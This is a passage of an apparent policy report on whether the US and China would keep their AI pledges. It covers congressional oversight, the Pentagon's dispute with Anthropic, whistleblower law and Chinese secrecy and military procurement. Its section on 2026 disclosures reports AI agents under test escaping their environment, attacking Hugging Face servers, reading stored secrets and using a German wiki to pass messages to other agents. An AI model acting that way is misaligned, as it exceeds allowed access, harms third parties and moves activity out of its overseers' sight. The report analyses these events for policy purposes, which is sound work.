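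The Senate committee's draft would go much further and write the review process itself into law. Liang says it would require covered systems to have human supervision, a means of stopping them, and records of how they selected targets, and would require the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures and near misses. But the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

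The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, but one broad provision would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, calls that a "big change". It would matter for the Shenzhen pledge because software that plans an operation may shape it more than software that guides a missile. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate had only the committee's text, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers still had to agree on one version.

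### Oversight in practice

When it is not passing laws, Congress relies on letters, hearings and reports. A week after Trump ordered the new directive, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, to ask how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced the role of commanders' judgment. A single senator cannot compel an answer, because only a committee or a chamber can issue a subpoena, and the majority party usually decides whether to issue one.

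Hearings can at least show where a rule falls short. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not guarantee control over AI-supported decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). That criticism applies to the Shenzhen pledge, which by Bessent's account calls only for a human to be "involved".

The State Department also owes Congress a yearly report, normally due by April 15, on whether countries keep their arms control promises. The report covers "commitments" as well as binding agreements, and past editions have assessed political commitments such as moratoria on nuclear tests. It is unclear whether the department will count the AI pledges as arms control. The report also covers American conduct, but it is a weaker check on Washington than it looks, because the executive branch is assessing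 itself and regularly finds the United States in compliance.

Some senators wanted more from the talks with China. On September 23, Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump before his meeting with Xi. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, describes the letter as a call for a "formal agreement". But in the passages it quotes, the senators support talks on guardrails and global standards and ask for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", without specifying a treaty or any other legal form. A treaty could need 67 votes in the Senate, 50 more than the number of senators who signed the letter.

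On the same day, other Democrats pushed in a different direction. Roll Call reports that Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer and his colleagues used Xi's visit to demand votes on tighter chip controls and accused Trump of giving China too much. A president who set aside a promise to Xi and cited military need might get more praise than anger from members who already consider the White House soft on China, even though critics of the pledges expect Congress to punish an American breach.

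The executive can also work around a Congress that fails to act. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to run the military's drone efforts, which needs authority from Congress. But according to a Pentagon memo of November 30, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not arrive (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo still requires the project's staff to consult Congress by the end of December, so lawmakers have influence but perhaps not a veto.

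### Chayes's argument and the dispute over Claude

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor and former State Department legal adviser under John F. Kennedy, argued in *An Inquiry into the Workings of Arms Control Agreements* (1972) that the ordinary workings of a large government do more to secure compliance than courts or penalties. To negotiate an agreement, a government must first get its own agencies to accept a position, so by the time it signs, many of the officials who could obstruct the agreement have already bargained over it. The agreement then shapes budgets and weapons plans, and government lawyers check new programmes against it. An official who wants to break it has to reopen a settled question and persuade colleagues whose plans assume compliance. Chayes expected similar pressures in the Soviet bureaucracy, so his argument challenges the view that only open societies keep their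 promises.

The Pentagon has routines of this kind. Breaking Defense reports that its 2023 directive came with a full-page decision flowchart for officials and a working group to guide weapons programmes, though experts told the publication that the revision imposed no major new limits. Such procedures can shape thousands of small decisions that never reach the president.

The dispute over Anthropic's model Claude tested how well such restraints hold when leaders dislike them. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to require that vendors accept "any lawful use"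 of their models. When Anthropic rejected the change, the Pentagon took coercive steps in February and March that Liang calls unprecedented, and it designated the company a supply chain risk. In June, NSPM-11 extended the Pentagon's position beyond Anthropic by directing agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the new policy.

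Routine did not stop the leadership from overriding a written restraint within about two months. This is limited evidence against a strong version of Chayes's argument. The Pentagon objected to a private company setting the limits, which is different from rejecting human control, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to use Claude in autonomous weapons. The military's lawyers also keep their role under "any lawful use." They will apply whatever rules exist, so it matters that the Pentagon is rewriting the main one, a directive.

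Chayes was also writing about agreements that agencies had spent years negotiating. Few officials have a stake in keeping a promise that two leaders make and the Treasury secretary then describes on television. No public order has yet turned the Shenzhen understanding into military procedure. If one does, Chayes's mechanism could start to work, and the pledge would become harder to ignore in daily practice, though its legal status would not change.

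Anthropic sued, claiming that the designation was retaliation for its speech. It could sue because the government had harmed it and it had rights of its own to assert. A broken promise to China would rarely harm an American company or citizen or give them a right to assert in court.

### The companies' pact

On September 29, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed another pledge, a one-page AI safety agreement, at the White House. It calls for "robust internal controls" against hacking and work with outside auditors but names no penalty, and Trump described it as "morally binding", according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

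On paper this is as weak as the pledges to China, but the signatories operate under laws they do not write. A company that publicly promises outside audits and then skips them might face regulators or shareholders who claim it misled them. California also passed its own law on audit standards in September. Trump's adviser David Sacks says existing laws penalize negligent firms, while safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Either way, someone outside the company can bring a case. When the president breaks a political commitment, there is usually no law to enforce, and the chief law enforcer is part of the same executive branch.

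### How much constraint is left

American law gives the four pledges uneven and mostly indirect support. The nuclear pledge has the firmest support because a statute states a similar policy, but the United States also had the least reason to break that pledge. No comparable domestic rule supports the promise to hold talks or the promise of an incident channel. If the White House learned of a serious incident at an American laboratory and chose not to tell Beijing, no court would order it to share the information.

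The law imposes some delay and disclosure on major military action. Lawyers must still review weapons, and the Pentagon must tell Congress when it changes its directive or waives parts of it. Those duties make it harder to reverse a pledge quietly, and they probably deter subordinate officials from departing from it on their own. They would not stop a president and defence secretary who agreed to loosen the rule. Dodge and Hochberg's premise that law enforces American promises is therefore mostly wrong for pledges of this kind, though it would be more accurate for a treaty with implementing legislation.

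If Congress enacted the Senate committee's draft, American commanders would have to follow detailed rules on human control whatever China did, and a president could not suspend those rules by announcing that Xi had cheated. The United States would then face the one-sided constraint that critics fear, but the constraint would come from a domestic law that Congress may want for its own reasons, and dropping the pledge to China would not remove it.

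## How insiders, reporters and companies expose American breaches

A promise that no court will enforce can still restrain the US government if officials expect someone to reveal a breach and someone else to punish it. Arms control writers use the term "societal verification" when citizens, employees and journalists, rather than inspectors, discover that a government has broken an agreement. Critics of the AI pledges assume that this works well in the United States. In 2026 it worked fairly well on American AI companies, though often slowly. It would probably work much less well on the secret military programmes that the nuclear and Shenzhen pledges cover.

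### An idea from disarmament writing

Joseph Rotblat was a physicist who left the atomic bomb project in 1944 and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for disarmament work. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he considered a world that had abolished nuclear weapons. A state that secretly kept even a few could blackmail the others. Inspectors and sensors would catch most cheating, but he thought weapons this destructive required near certainty of detection. So he wanted the treaty to give every citizen a legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Scientists would also keep a register of colleagues and notice when a specialist changed jobs or stopped publishing.

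Rotblat traced the idea to the writings of Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman in the late 1950s. Bohn wanted governments to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspecting agency. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested that the accused government pay a tax-free reward of a million dollars. In a 1958 poll in six democracies, at least half of the respondents said they would report secret work on nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84 percent, compared with 69 percent of everyone else, though saying this in a poll is much easier than doing it at the risk of prison.

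The AI pledges include none of these mechanisms. They don't give Americans a right to report a breach to Beijing or an international body, and anyone who disclosed classified information in doing so could go to prison. Insiders are left with an informal route, in which they tell an American official or reporter and China reads about it later.

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements disagree about how much to rely on insiders. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective". In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Both works are mainly about developing large AI models, which takes many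 people. Baker and colleagues' caution matters more for a military programme that a government can keep small.

### From a hidden breach to a political cost

Exposing a breach takes several steps. An employee has to learn of the breach and recognise it as one, then decide to speak and find somebody safe to tell. That person, perhaps a reporter or a member of a congressional committee, has to confirm the story and choose to pursue it. Finally, someone has to penalise the government or company.

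The first steps depend heavily on how many people know. Suppose each insider has a 3 percent chance of speaking. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If 20 people know, it is 46 percent, and if five know, 14 percent. If the people they tell expose the breach half of the time, the 20-person programme has a 23 percent chance of exposure, barely higher than the 20 percent assumed for China in the earlier example.

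These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that each insider decides independently. In practice, a shared fear of prosecution could keep all 20 quiet. But the arithmetic shows why a commercial AI laboratory and a small classified unit can have very different chances of exposure, so no single detection rate fits the whole United States.

Insiders may also struggle to recognise a breach. An engineer might know that targeting software selects hundreds of targets an hour but not how closely officers review those targets. Even an engineer who knew both could not tell whether the practice broke the Shenzhen understanding, because it is loosely worded.

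Speaking out can cost insiders money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in company equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Whether other employees would take the same risk depends partly on what the law offers them.

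### Whom the law protects

The most specific law in force is *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025). It forbids developers of the largest AI models to punish "covered employees" for reporting certain dangers, but these are only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

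A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a specific danger from a "catastrophic risk". The term means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but the list does not include reporters or outside safety groups.

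SB 53 would do little to expose a broken promise to China. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and a president can usually break a political commitment lawfully. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. SB 53 would probably not help an employee who learned that the Pentagon was using the company's model in breach of the Shenzhen understanding.

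The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which is still a bill, is much broader. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure broke no law. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, and no employment contract could remove those rights. Like SB 53, the bill does not protect disclosures to the press.

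Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the protections' best chance of a vote. There is no sign that Congress had enacted them by early December. On November 30 the House postponed a vote on a separate bill for contractor whistleblowers after an objection that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

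People who hold classified information are the most likely to know about a breach of a military pledge, but they are in a much weaker position. Existing law protects federal civil servants who report illegality, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety. If the information is classified, they must take it to an authorised recipient, such as an inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. Members of the armed forces can go to an inspector general or to Congress. Intelligence staff use a separate procedure to report to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general. An agency can retaliate by revoking a security clearance, which ends most careers in the field, and courts rarely review the reasons.

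A civil servant would also have to explain why breaking a political commitment counts as wrongdoing. Reporting a violation of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would be easier than reporting a violation of the Shenzhen understanding.

Anyone who gives classified documents to a reporter risks prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, and judges have not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, received a 45-month sentence in 2021 for leaking documents about American drone strikes.

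The official route can still expose a president. In August 2019 an intelligence official filed a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress. The inspector general then told the House intelligence committee that the complaint existed, and the public could read it about six weeks after it was filed. The House impeached Trump in December, the Senate acquitted him in February, and Trump fired the inspector general in April. The complaint led to impeachment only because the inspector general alerted Congress despite his superior's refusal to share it, and because a House majority wanted to act.

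### What became public in 2026

The best-known AI case began around the weekend of July 11, 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to a hacking test, according to Fortune (2026). They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

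Two other incidents, also involving OpenAI's agents, took much longer to come out.

| Incident | When it happened | How it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Around July 11 | Hugging Face announced it on July 16, and OpenAI named its own models on July 21 | 5 days, then 10 |
| Takeover of a German wiki | May and June | Outside researchers published their findings on September 4 | 2 to 4 months |
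| Entry into an Australian health statistics service | June | OpenAI disclosed it, and the press had the story by September 23 | About 3 months |

Outsiders forced the first two disclosures. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* that Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it announced the breach. Researchers found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had left on a German programming wiki, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The agents used the site as a bulletin board for other agents, Reuters reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by advocates for AI whistleblowers, Koch (2026) accuses OpenAI of keeping at least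 one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

Other disclosures look more voluntary, though they came after the Hugging Face attack had drawn attention to the problem. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, the same day as two independent research firms, but it still had not disclosed everything, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*. Companies disclosed further incidents in September, some involving government websites, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

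Mandatory reporting might not have revealed the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer can also count, in narrower circumstances. The state keeps these reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

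Some of the most damaging information came from inside OpenAI. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports this account in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, based on a letter from House Democrats that cites the *New York Times*. On August 31, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from the lawmakers without mentioning the warnings.

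An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September and warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The resignation went viral, according to Lau and colleagues, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the industry to slow its development of AI.

The exposures brought political pressure on AI companies. House Democrats called for AI chief executives to testify (NewsRadio 1040 WHO, *House Democrats Urge AI CEOs To Testify On Hacks*, 2026), and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents on September 30 (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and that Florida sought to bar the company from developing new ones without independent safeguards. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, so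 the exposures did not lead to new federal limits.

Insiders may also have been punished. Two days after OpenAI signed the White House safety accord in September, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside safety group Redwood Research. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, but they deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Koch adds that Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

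Whoever is right, employees elsewhere can see that talking to outside experts is risky. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would specifically protect disclosures to private safety groups. The law mostly protects people who report to officials, but much of what the public learned in 2026 came from outside researchers and the press.

### Why secret programmes are harder to expose

Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking its servers, and anyone could read the edits on the German wiki. The victims and researchers needed no security clearance and could publish what they found. But if American software started a major attack without human approval, the people under attack could not tell whether an officer had approved it. Only insiders would know, and most of them would risk prison by telling a reporter.

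Secret American programmes do leak. Reporters exposed classified biodefence projects in 2001, and the documents that Hale leaked appeared in October 2015. But those documents mostly described drone operations from 2011 to 2013, so the public learned about them at least two years late. If autonomous weapons gave the United States an advantage in a short war, a similar delay would mean exposure came long after the country had benefited. The risk of a later scandal might still deter a president, but probably less than the risk of exposure within a week.

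The military's dependence on commercial AI makes secrecy somewhat harder. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, but Maven continued without it. The dispute over Claude became public because Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms. In both cases people learned much more about what the military wanted from a supplier than about what commanders did with the technology.

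The chance of exposure differs greatly among the four pledges. The public can find out without a whistleblower whether the two governments held their promised talks. On the incident channel, American openness could constrain Washington. Many serious incidents will happen at private companies and eventually reach the press, and Beijing will know whether it received a warning. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face happened now, Chinese officials could read about it within days and ask why Washington had not told them. Washington could answer that the incident fell below the threshold for a warning, since neither government has published a threshold.

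The critics' claim that Americans would expose their own government's breach is weakest for the nuclear and Shenzhen pledges. A formal change in American policy would probably become public, because many officials would handle it and Congress would hear about at least some of it. But a classified exception for one weapon or one operation could stay hidden for years.

### How openness makes American promises worth more

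Openness can help the United States get a better deal, although critics treat it as a handicap. In *Reliable Partners* (2003), the political scientist Charles Lipson argued that democracies rarely fight one another because they are better at making lasting agreements. Outsiders can watch them debate and decide, their constitutions give policy some continuity, and their leaders may lose votes if they break public promises.

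Part of the argument applies to the AI pledges. China can read the Pentagon's directive, follow the defence bill through Congress and watch the hearings without sending an inspector. This makes American compliance easier to check, and China should be willing to offer more for a promise it can check. If American restraint is worth 100 to China, a promise is worth 90 if China thinks it has a 90 percent chance of being kept, and 50 if China thinks the chance is 50 percent. The United States could ask for more in return for the more credible promise. In the earlier test of whether a pledge is worth making, that would raise B, the benefit to the United States, provided that China delivered its concessions up front or kept its promise to deliver them later.

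Lipson's case is strongest when both sides are democracies and can observe each other's policies. China can observe American policy far more easily than the United States can observe China's. American openness also lets China see the United States abandon its promises, as when Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Chinese officials may conclude that an American commitment lasts only until the next election.

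China also has reason to doubt that the public record is complete. For example, the rule that keeps AI out of critical nuclear decisions may now be in a classified annex. China can learn a good deal about American policy from public sources, but it cannot be sure that a secret unit follows that policy.

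## What constrains China's party-state, and what it can hide

China can read the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States has no comparable public record of how the Chinese armed forces control their AI. Chinese law makes it dangerous for an insider to supply one. Beijing may still be under some restraint. The party has strong means of making its own officials obey, and much of China's civilian AI work is open to anyone who reads Chinese or can download a model.

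### Why Chinese insiders rarely speak

A revised State Secrets Law took effect in May 2024. In addition to state secrets, it protects "work secrets", which are matters that fall short of a state secret but could do harm if disclosed. Officials may therefore not know whether a fact is safe to discuss. People who handle secrets need permission to travel abroad, and restrictions on them continue for a time after they leave the job. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extended the definition of espionage to cover any documents or data that bear on national security and interests, without defining "interests".

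The heaviest penalty is death. In 2016 state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a former technician at a cryptography institute, to death for selling about 150,000 secret documents to a foreign spy agency. Huang acted for money, but Chinese law offers no defence to someone who passes military secrets abroad out of conscience.

Szilard proposed rewards for reporting treaty violations, but China pays its citizens to report spies. Since 2022 the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, has offered 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) or more for the most valuable tips.

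The earlier calculation assumed that each American insider had a 3 percent chance of speaking, so a secret shared by 200 people would almost certainly come out. If the chance for each Chinese insider is 0.1 percent, a secret shared by 200 people has only an 18 percent chance of coming out. With 2,000 people, the chance rises to 86 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a very large Chinese programme could still leak. The leak would be more likely to reach a foreign intelligence service than a newspaper, but intelligence services can lose their sources. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned about 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012.

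Some Chinese insiders do reveal what the government hides. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in Beijing, wrote to two broadcasters that the health ministry was hiding most of the city's SARS cases. Neither used the letter, but *Time* magazine published the claim, and within two weeks the party had dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. Jiang could turn to a foreign outlet, and other doctors could see the epidemic on their own wards. However, an engineer who knew that a drone unit attacked without human approval would have only classified evidence.

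That engineer couldn't take the evidence to a Chinese judge or editor either. The party supervises the courts through its political and legal committees, and in 2017 the country's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence. Xi told state media in 2016 that they belong to the party. Chinese reporters do sometimes expose local corruption, but they aren't allowed to report military secrets.

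### Who would have to carry out a pledge

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party. It answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, while the defence ministry mainly handles relations with foreign militaries. Civilian ministries have even less say. The commission has legal power to make its own regulations for the armed forces, so a rule from the internet regulator does not bind a missile brigade unless the commission adopts it.

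| Body | What it does on AI | Authority over the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Central Military Commission | Commands the PLA and writes its regulations | Full |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Handles diplomacy on AI and explains China's position | None |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registers public AI services and receives incident reports | None |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Runs industrial policy and oversees a think tank, CAICT, that tests models | None over troops, but it supervises defence universities |
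| TC260 | Writes national standards for cybersecurity and AI safety | None |
| CNCERT | Warns of cyber incidents and responds to them | None |
| CnAISDA | Acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes | None |

The China AI Safety and Development Association dates only from February 2025. China itself describes it as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The association gives foreign researchers somebody to talk to, but it could not tell them how a Chinese warship uses AI.

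China's civilian ministries may not always know what the military is doing. On January 11, 2007, the PLA destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a missile. The foreign ministry did not confirm the test until January 23, and foreign officials wondered whether Chinese diplomats had known about it in advance.

Xi made the Lima and Shenzhen pledges in person and can order the PLA to comply, which avoids part of this problem. The incident channel is less dependable. The Chinese agency that will staff it has not been publicly identified, and if it is the foreign ministry or the Cyberspace Administration, the person who answers may know nothing about an accident in a military system.

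An order from Xi does not guarantee obedience. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the Central Military Commission's two vice chairmen. An earlier purge removed the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. If the corruption charges are true, officers at the top of the PLA deceived the leadership for years. Fear of the party's investigators gives officers a strong reason to follow an order that Xi cares about, but an equally strong reason to hide any failure to follow it. If they hid such a failure, even China's leaders might not know that the country had broken its promise.

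### How civil-military fusion works

Much of the work on Chinese military AI happens outside the military. Hu Jintao introduced civil-military fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy and chaired a party commission on it since 2017. Under that commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and its defence science agency supervise the state arms makers, while the Central Military Commission's equipment department manages weapons buying. Each body has its own budget and interests, so "fusion" is more an ambition than a single chain of command.

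The best public evidence on AI comes from contracts. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) gathered 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract in 2023 or 2024. They identified these notices using keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The notices name 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The study looks closely at the 338 that won at least two.

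Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were "nontraditional vendors", the study's term for companies that do not report state ownership. These newer companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But state-owned firms, including the old arms conglomerates, received $242.9 million, about 63 percent of the recorded value going to the 338. Their average contract was worth more than four times a nontraditional vendor's.

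McFaul and colleagues explain that a firm that does well on a public tender may gain access to contracts that the PLA offers by invitation, often at higher margins than civilian sales. Public tender notices may therefore show how a company enters military work but miss most of what it does afterwards.

Universities also compete for contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15, and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian tracker of defence links rated it "low risk".

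The study has large gaps, which it discloses. It excludes classified contracts, and part of the data for early 2023 is missing. The notices that give a price total $535.5 million, which is tiny compared with a yearly military budget of several hundred billion dollars. Ownership is also hard to establish. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, formally separated from the speech-recognition company iFlytek in 2021, but its new owners included iFlytek executives.

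AI can also reach China's military through open models, such as those that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek lets anyone download. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* finds that private firms lead state-owned ones in selling tools built on DeepSeek's models to the PLA, and that some military pilot projects are under way. Because contractors can adapt open models without the laboratory's help, a promise from DeepSeek about military use would do very little to restrain it.

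In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Center for a New American Security, 2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai warned against overrating the policy. They argued that American officials often described fusion as accomplished when much of it was still aspiration. State arms makers guarded their position, private firms faced serious barriers, and Beijing had borrowed many of the policy's ideas from how the Pentagon works with American industry. *China's Military-Civil Fusion and Military Procurement* (2021) similarly treats the policy's record as a sign of how hard China finds it to bring market forces into its state sector.

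In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a congressional commission, Kania (2023) shifted emphasis slightly, calling the policy a "consequential component" of Beijing's plan to overtake the United States. This is compatible with Kania's earlier position, and the CSET figures fit both. Private companies now win a real share of military AI work, but the figures can't show that the policy caused this, and they don't support the idea that every Chinese technology company is a branch of the army.

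American laboratories also work for their country's military. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million exceeds the total value of all the priced notices in the CSET study, although actual spending may be lower and the comparison leaves out the PLA's secret contracts. Buying AI from civilian firms is therefore poor evidence of bad faith.

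The two countries differ more clearly in what happens when a company objects. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, suffered for it and went to court. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and no Chinese AI company has publicly fought the PLA over how the military uses a model. Some may resist quietly by declining to bid or dragging out the work, but outsiders would learn little from that.

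### Reasons for Beijing to comply

Concentrated power makes it easy for Beijing both to break a pledge and to enforce one. The leadership can impose a rule on AI without the two-thirds Senate vote that a US treaty requires. Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes layers of Chinese policy that run from binding regulation to voluntary standards, and the binding layer can be quite strict. One recent regulation bans companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But before finalizing it, regulators dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to meet, so Chinese companies have some influence over the rules they follow.

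Since August 2023, developers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. This gives Beijing information about its AI companies that Washington largely lacks about American ones. But the requirement does not cover models that a company keeps to itself, or the PLA.

Incident reporting is more relevant to the September pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, commends China's binding rules on such reporting. Since November 2025, most network operators in China have had to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities within four hours, while California gives developers 15 days. Beijing may therefore hear about an accident at a Chinese laboratory well before Washington hears about one at an American laboratory.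 If China then failed to use the channel, its silence would more probably be deliberate.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese regulators were still focused on information security and political content, and that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter. CAICT, the state-affiliated tester, had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger remote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. These priorities are changing. In February 2026 CAICT widened its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and by September the national regulator was also warning about loss of control.

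The party has its own reason to worry about software that acts without permission, because it insists on commanding the army, the courts and the press. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) sets Xi's September call for human control beside the foreign ministry's dismissal of American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Beijing seems to want AI that is both powerful and obedient. This fits the narrow pledges fairly well, since they call for human control without limiting the pace of development.

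It is less clear whether the PLA shares this caution. For years its own publications have criticized commanders for the "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation or make an operational decision. A military with that opinion of its officers could find automated decisions attractive, and so could a leader who distrusts generals. In the earlier model, China's v, the value of the activity it has promised to avoid, may be low for Xi and high for a theatre commander.

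China's concern for its international standing adds some pressure to keep its commitments. In July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats such institutions as part of a bid to write the rules. A country with that ambition would lose credibility if others caught it breaking a simple promise about human control. But it would lose credibility only if it were caught, so this motive best protects pledges whose violation others could see.

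### Would anyone in China punish a breach?

Jessica Weeks's *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) argues that autocrats can face audience costs, the domestic political penalty for breaking a public commitment, when other members of the elite can remove them and disapprove of backing down, and when foreigners can see that removal is possible. Political scientists had previously assumed that mainly democracies generate such costs. Weeks compared how often targets resisted threats in military disputes. Threats from single-party states were about as credible as those from democracies, while threats from personalist dictators, who control the people who might remove them, were less credible.

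China was a good example of the first type when Weeks wrote, but it fits less well now. Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has since purged generals he had promoted himself. If senior officials cannot safely discuss replacing him, they have little to threaten him with.

Even a stronger Politburo might not punish Xi for secretly breaking an AI agreement. Weeks studied threats, and the elites she describes punish a leader who looks weak. An official who learned that China had secretly given its drones more autonomy than Xi had promised Trump might well approve. Few people outside the military programme would learn of it at all.

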